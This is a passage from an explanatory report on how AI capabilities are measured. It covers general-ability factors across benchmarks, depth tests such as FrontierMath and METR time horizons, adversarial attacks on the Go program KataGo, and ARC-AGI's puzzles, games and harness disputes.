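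His better evidence comes from comparing two periods, with seven models in each, on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Release dates cannot explain much of this fall, because the models in each period came out within about a year of each other. Saturation might explain it. Once most models score around 90% on a test, the differences between them are small and largely noise, so the test's correlations with other tests weaken whether or not the models have specialised.

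Krakauer also removed the first component. Scores on the mathematics contest and graduate science tests were still positively correlated, as were scores on school mathematics and coding, but the average correlation between the five tests was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another.

The method automatically produces a negative average correlation, so that average is not evidence of trade-offs. His five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so once he removes it, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above average on one test must then be below average on others. For five tests with similar amounts of remaining variance, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The way the tests pair up is more informative, though it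 is also based on 19 models.

### What one number leaves out

Epoch also found a second component, which was much weaker and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as doing office work in a simulated company or operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

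Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their single-number formula. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that recent Claude models still have an advantage in software, but that their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

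These comparisons use versions of the index restricted to one domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The method makes scores in every domain rise at the same overall pace, so it can show that one company's models are relatively strong in mathematics, but not whether AI in general is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

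A single number nevertheless predicts a model's scores almost as well as several do. Zhu hid the scores for each of twelve tests of professional work in turn and predicted them from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors' advantage was statistically reliable with the best-fitting prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Someone choosing a model for general use would therefore lose little by relying on the average, though the test for a particular kind of work is still useful to anyone who needs a model for that work.

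### Scales chosen in advance

The ADeLe Team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. In its view, the method works for people because human abilities are stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Neither condition holds for AI, where the population of models changes every few months. Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that all current models have or all lack, because it relies on differences between them. The team points out that different studies have found one, two and three factors in language models.

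They also argue that it is inconsistent to describe models with one to three abilities while calling their performance jagged, meaning that it differs greatly between tasks people expect to be about equally hard. Both descriptions can be true, however. In the invented table, lowering every law score by 30 points gave all four models the same weakness without affecting the components. Models that are jagged in the same places would still have a strong general factor. This strengthens the team's main objection, because the factor can hide the gaps that matter to a user.

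Their alternative, ADeLe, defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Each ability has a written scale for rating how much of it a question demands. Testers plot how often a model succeeds as the demand rises, which gives a profile of that model without reference to any others. They can then compare the profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

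The team tested these predictions on 15 models, using tasks that were not used to build the predictor. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The method therefore has predictive value, although the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now far behind the best. The choice of 18 abilities is also open to dispute. The team argues that the initial list matters less than checking which of its abilities help to predict results.

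A September 2026 extension of the ECI shows how much the choice of test-takers matters. It adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests. The extension therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering (mostly older tests that models have nearly saturated).

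In this version, the best models scored higher than every human group on the scientific axis. On the fluid axis, which depends mainly on abstract puzzles, they probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts. The four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did.

The exact positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available. The calculation produced a single set of axes only after its designers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Regardless of these details, a factor that looks general among language models may stop looking general once the comparison includes people.

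### One ability or many investments?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor among models. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can't improve performance on one task without improving it on the others. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores would then rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers fund progress in each field to meet that demand.

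Benchmark scores would be strongly correlated if models that are strong in one field were strong in all of them, but also if developers prepared for every well-known benchmark before a release. More correlations of the same kind therefore cannot settle the question.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one ability determined performance in every field. But they might buy the data and still get wide generalisation from it. The training experiments also fit the contingent explanation better, because gains in distant domains were usually small, although most of the experiments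 used small models.

A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual that no developer has prepared for. It would support the deep explanation if scores closely follow the general factor, and the contingent explanation if models with high general scores do no better than weaker ones. Epoch notes that outsiders do not know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for it. It also notes that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

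Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a step towards such a test. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch keeps the game secret so that developers cannot train models on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved on these puzzles, although developers probably did not train them on this game. Models also do nearly as well at large programming projects in rare languages as in common ones.

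These results count against the extreme contingent view, in which nothing improves unless a developer invests in improving it. They support a single ability less strongly, because the models may be drawing on related training. The game is well known, so it probably appears in their training data, and practice at chess or other puzzles may help. Rare programming languages share most of their logic with common ones. Epoch still considers the cause of the correlations an open question, and suggests that the factor might partly reflect how long a model can reason coherently.

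Thomson's old idea offers an explanation between the two. Models may have many separate skills that different fields share, as in the argument for transfer, and most benchmarks may use several of them. If so, scores on a new benchmark should follow the general factor closely when the benchmark resembles existing ones, and less closely the more it differs. A single ability would not produce this decline. Distinguishing between these two explanations would take a series of unfamiliar tests, each less like what models have already learned.

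## How can depth in one field be tested?

Contamination and saturation can make a score misrepresent depth even when every question comes from one field. Any analysis that compares fields has the same problems because it is based on these scores.

### What a sound test needs

A test of depth needs questions that range from easy to beyond the reach of experts. If all of them are hard, weak systems score zero and the test can't measure their improvement. The test also saturates quickly if no questions are hard enough. Easy questions are worth keeping even for strong systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image.

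Testers also need problems whose answers the model hasn't seen in training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI also tested it on flaws from June to August 2026, and it scored 39%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 5.5% on the newer flaws. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop in scores doesn't measure contamination, but it shows that Astra's 100% was not complete mastery.

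The comparison group should consist of practitioners. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. This comparison is still imperfect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals start each task without background, as a new employee would, and so probably take longer than someone who already knew the project.

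Finally, each system should attempt every question several times. METR uses six attempts per task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single attempt per task would have given a similar average without showing which tasks a user could rely on GPT-5 to do.

### Expert examinations and their ceilings

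FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that a model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer for automatic checking. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. These times are estimates of effort, not results from a group of mathematicians who sat the test.

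On the day FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was 6.25%, or three of 48 problems, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

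The first and last scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch had corrected two faulty Tier 4 problems and given models ten times as much text to work with before it introduced the revised version. These changes probably account for only a small part of the rise.

A more serious worry is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have favoured the problems OpenAI could see.

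Repeated runs on Tier 4 can also reach the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, only four of which were the same, for a total of eight. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports an earlier experiment on the easier tiers, in which 32 runs of GPT-5 suggested that the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 50% as more runs were added.

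The table uses percentages that OpenAI published for five models to show what saturation can hide. GPQA Diamond is part of the GPQA science benchmark, and Terminal-Bench Science is a newer test of scientific work at the command line.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 97.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 83.0 | 22.4 |
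| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 87.8 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 73.2 | 30.0 |

These models have similar scores on GPQA Diamond, but on Terminal-Bench Science the best solves three times as many tasks as the weakest. The scores don't contradict each other, because the two tests require different skills. However, GPQA Diamond scores are already too close to the maximum to show a large improvement.

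A near-perfect score also gives only a lower limit on Astra's ability, because the score would hardly change if Astra could solve problems far harder than those in Tier 4. The test doesn't cover everything mathematicians do. It checks final answers, so a model can earn full credit for an answer it couldn't prove, and it doesn't measure whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving.

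### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem avoids the ceiling on test scores, and its solution can't be in the training data. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Such checking is strict, but it takes time from the few people able to do it.

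Software did much of the checking for VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which have similar formulas. For a two-by-two matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a large matrix with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. VP ≠ VNP implies that no method can find the permanent with a similarly manageable number.

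On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so people don't need to trust the model or follow its argument line by line. They still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the theorem they meant.

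Some open problems also allow partial credit. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. A tester can measure progress on such a problem without waiting for a complete solution, which in this case would lower the bound to 2.

These results show great depth in parts of mathematics, but they don't give a success rate. A company that announces three solved problems might have tried four or four thousand, and readers can't tell which from the announcements alone. The solved problems may also have suited the model's methods unusually well. To estimate a rate, testers would have to publish a list of problems in advance, fix the number of attempts and the computing budget, and report every failure.

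Readers can also easily credit a result to the wrong system. AGI Society points out that when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the proof came from an internal model stronger than Astra. Astra formalised and checked the proof, so the announcement was poor evidence that Astra could have found it itself.

### How long a task can a system complete?

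METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It pays people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person who needs an hour and another who needs four give a figure of two hours. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so the 80% horizon is two hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, which is usually much longer than the AI system works.

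Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but a given set of tasks can only measure them up to a limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An older critique, *How to game the METR plot*, noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

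METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year. Human completion times are less certain for these longer tasks, because paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive and testers often have to estimate the time instead.

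METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

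Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans don't always make it harder for AI by equal amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in the horizon could partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises.

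The horizon also differs greatly between fields. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons of an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks, but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen. Models have since become much better at using computers, so those figures are out of date, but METR still expects horizons across all paid work to span several orders of magnitude.

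A model's horizon can differ even between similar kinds of work. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2.3 hours on METR's tasks and 14.5 hours in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses unusual machine-learning problems. A reported horizon is therefore incomplete without the set of tasks used to measure it.

### Unevenness inside a field

An average can hide large differences between jobs within a field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team's tasks were split evenly between the two, the average would be 52%. If nine in ten were monitoring, it would be about 74%, even though the agents' abilities were the same.

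Some of the difference could come from task length, since one kind of task may take longer than the other. In the same data, success was lower on longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

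Fitting METR's curve to these two figures, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points allow only a rough fit, but the result is far below the working week that METR's tasks suggest. Everyday research is harder for agents than tasks with complete instructions and a clear end point.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate real ability by a factor of 133, comparing a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success with one of roughly 12 minutes inside OpenAI. The comparison is convincing evidence that benchmarks overstate ability, but the size of the gap is unconvincing because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring it. Some of the tasks that employees gave the agents may also have been impossible.

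In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose publishing a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. A profile would be more useful to users than an average score, provided the tests cover the model's weak spots.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human but had a weakness that escaped notice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat the second program. It won against KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the second program's groups, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method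 and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Later defences stopped the original attack but not new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defended programs against newly trained attackers. The attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that had practised on positions from the original attack, 81% against a program trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program with a different kind of neural network. Most of the successful attacks still relied on rings of stones.

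The attackers could play far more practice games than any human opponent could, against a program that never changed. Deployed software is often open to the same kind of attack. Ordinary games measure depth only in the positions that good players tend to reach, so a program whose opponents will look for weaknesses should also be tested against opponents who do this.

### What a high score licenses

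A high score on a sound test justifies expecting similar results on new tasks of the same kind, with the same harness and scoring, but not assuming that the system can do the rest of the field, withstand an opponent, or learn another field. To test whether it can learn another field, testers need something closer to ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments.

The usefulness of the score also depends on whether work in the field can be checked automatically. Suppose a system writes correct code on a quarter of its attempts, and a reliable program can recognise correct code. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will include at least one success about 94% of the time, and the checker will find it. In a field such as contract law, an expert would have to read all ten drafts, which may take longer than writing one. The 94% figure is too high when a system fails the same task on every attempt,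 as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's medium-length tasks.

Automatic checking also makes depth easier to create through reinforcement learning. This probably helps explain why models are so strong in mathematics and coding, but it may not be the whole explanation. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had GPT-5.4 rate METR's tasks on various properties, and found it hard to describe what models do well using simple, measurable properties. But those tasks were all chosen to allow automatic scoring, so they provide little evidence about fields without it.

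METR's other work suggests that the difference is large. The agents it tested did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

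Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But such ratings depend on who the judges are and where they set the bar, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

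## How can generalisation to an unseen domain be tested?

A test of cross-domain generalisation must hold out a whole domain, not just the test questions. Such a domain is hard to find, and it is even harder to prove that neither the system nor its developers prepared for it.

### What "unseen" can mean

For a program trained only to win at chess, a position it has never encountered is a new item, finding the quickest way to lose is a new task in a familiar domain, and contract law is a new domain. Under Chollet's developer-aware standard, the domain must also be new to the program's developers.

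Chollet also ranks generalisation by degree.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations its developers fully specified | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a task it has practised | A program that labels new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Many related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
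| Extreme | Unfamiliar tasks across an unknown range of domains | A person |

Cross-domain generalisation is closest to the extreme degree, while an ordinary held-out test mostly measures the local one.

The same behaviour can show different degrees of generalisation, depending on how the system learned it. A robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen has generalised broadly if it trained in three kitchens, but perhaps only locally if it trained in three million. AI companies seldom publish what their models trained on, so outsiders often can't tell how far a model has generalised. The developers may not know either, because nobody can read trillions of words.

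### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to build a test that nobody can prepare for. Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and an annual contest. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. Under this definition, a system must be able to learn new skills but need not start with a broad range of them.

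*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first two versions work. Each puzzle typically contains three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of its outline. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

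The puzzles contain no words or facts about the world. They draw only on "core knowledge", the basic concepts that children usually have before the age of four, such as object persistence, one shape being inside another, and counting small numbers. Having read a lot of text should therefore give a system no advantage.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has public puzzles for practice and two hidden sets of 120 each. The foundation tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set. These models run on their makers' computers, so the foundation has to send the puzzles there, and they could leak. It keeps the other set fully private by using it only to test contest entries that work offline.

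The human baseline for the first version came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes for one from the second.

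The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

### Why hiding the puzzles was not enough

Developers can train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. The technical paper describes a simple method in which a model writes new puzzles in the same format and attempts them, a program checks its answers, and the successful reasoning becomes training data. After millions of rounds, most of the hidden puzzles will closely resemble something the model has practised. The model then needs only local generalisation to solve puzzles meant to test broader generalisation.

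This is easier because the rules in the evaluation puzzles are mostly new combinations of familiar concepts. Vakde, who built a small solver in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that every concept needed in the public evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced direct evidence of such preparation. The foundation gave the model grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI's files assign to those numbers. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material. Chollet and colleagues could not determine whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it had helped. A high score on these puzzles is still evidence of generalisation, but weaker evidence than the same score would have been in 2019.

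### Games without instructions

The foundation changed the format for ARC-AGI-3, which it launched on 25 March 2026. The new version has 135 small games: 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are reserved for the contest (*Schema*, 2026).

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. In one public game, the player has to find a way through a maze, then learn how to deal with guards, and later with guards that patrol.

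Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers again relied only on core knowledge, so they excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

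The games also have to differ from existing video games and from each other. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule only catches near-duplicates. Suppose the shortest solution to each game is 1,000 lines long. The games would count as too similar only if a joint solution fit into 1,000 lines, which leaves no room for any difference between them. If they shared 900 lines, the joint solution would need 1,100, and both games would pass. The hidden games could therefore have a great deal in common with the public ones, although the technical paper recommends making hidden sets unlike anything public.

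### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds. For each completed level, the score is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the median number taken by the people who completed that level. If the median is 20, a system that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system that tries everything therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually wins. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Later levels have more weight. If the weights were proportional to the level number, a system that finished only the first of six levels would score about 5% for the game.

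The score counts only actions that affect the game, not the thinking between them. Unlike Chollet's formula, it also does not account for what the system knew before the game began. A model that had practised on a million similar games would need few actions in a new one, and the score would not distinguish it from a fast learner that had never played any.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The 100% means that at least some people can finish each game, not that most people can. The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game they saw. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another. Across all 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts,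 or 42%. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

The forum post *momom2's Shortform* criticises the metric because it guarantees a high human score and conceals superhuman performance. This is a fair objection to the slogan but a poor reason to dismiss the early AI scores, since 0.26% is also far below 48%.

The foundation has since loosened the scoring. It originally took h from the second-best player, whose result sometimes depended heavily on luck, and capped each level at 100%. ARC Prize says a score of 100% means matching the median on every level, but this is no longer strictly true. Under the higher cap, 115% on one level can offset 85% on another with the same weight.

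### From 0.26% to a perfect score in eight months

Progress was slow at first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the foundation's Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on the same games in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

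Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting in the second harness, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra did better than a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical person. Once a model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after learning to win.

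Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It developed a shorthand for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. It also wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan sequences of moves. This looks much more like learning a game than recalling one.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

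Other companies' models soon produced similar results. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize does not name the harness for Fable 5.2's higher score on its results page, but it is presumably the adapter. The leading models are almost tied in that harness and up to 31 points apart in the other. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.8%, remain far behind.

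### Which harness is the fair test?

The dispute began before Astra's release. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had made Sol look much less able than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote only a sixth as much text.

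OpenAI concluded that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

According to The Decoder, the foundation's deeper reason for restricting harnesses was to measure the model's own general intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into software built for a particular task. This applies the developer-aware standard to harnesses, and some clearly fail it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With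 this harness, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to the model.

Part of that increase came from Zeng and colleagues repeating any game on which the model scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result. But most of it came from a good method. People supplied that method after they knew what kind of games the model would face, so the result is weak evidence that Sol could have worked out how to approach an unfamiliar domain on its own.

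Memory settings are different because nobody designed them for these games, and OpenAI uses the same ones for conversation and programming. The human testers could also remember their thoughts from a moment earlier. The adapter is therefore the fairer test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, and it also tests a useful skill, deciding what to write down before forgetting the rest. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do that too, and now publishes both scores.

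Astra's scores at different reasoning settings suggest how much its performance depends on memory. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. The low setting may have scored worse than no reasoning because the harness discarded the reasoning, whereas a model that does not reason privately may write more of its thinking in its notes. In the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

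TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticises the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. But the article's title goes too far, because the harness and the model both contributed a great deal. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings, even though this was on the public games, where its official score was higher than on the semi-private ones.

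### Systems built for the test

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen's system, entered under the team name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best entry in 2025 had scored 24.03%. Three other teams passed the contest's 85% target. Tufa Labs won the separate, harder ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so leaked answers are very unlikely to explain its score.

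ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these contest entries as purpose-built for the ARC Prize and limited to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles. Chen's result therefore raises the question of whether a system has generalised if its developer built it to pass a test of generalisation.

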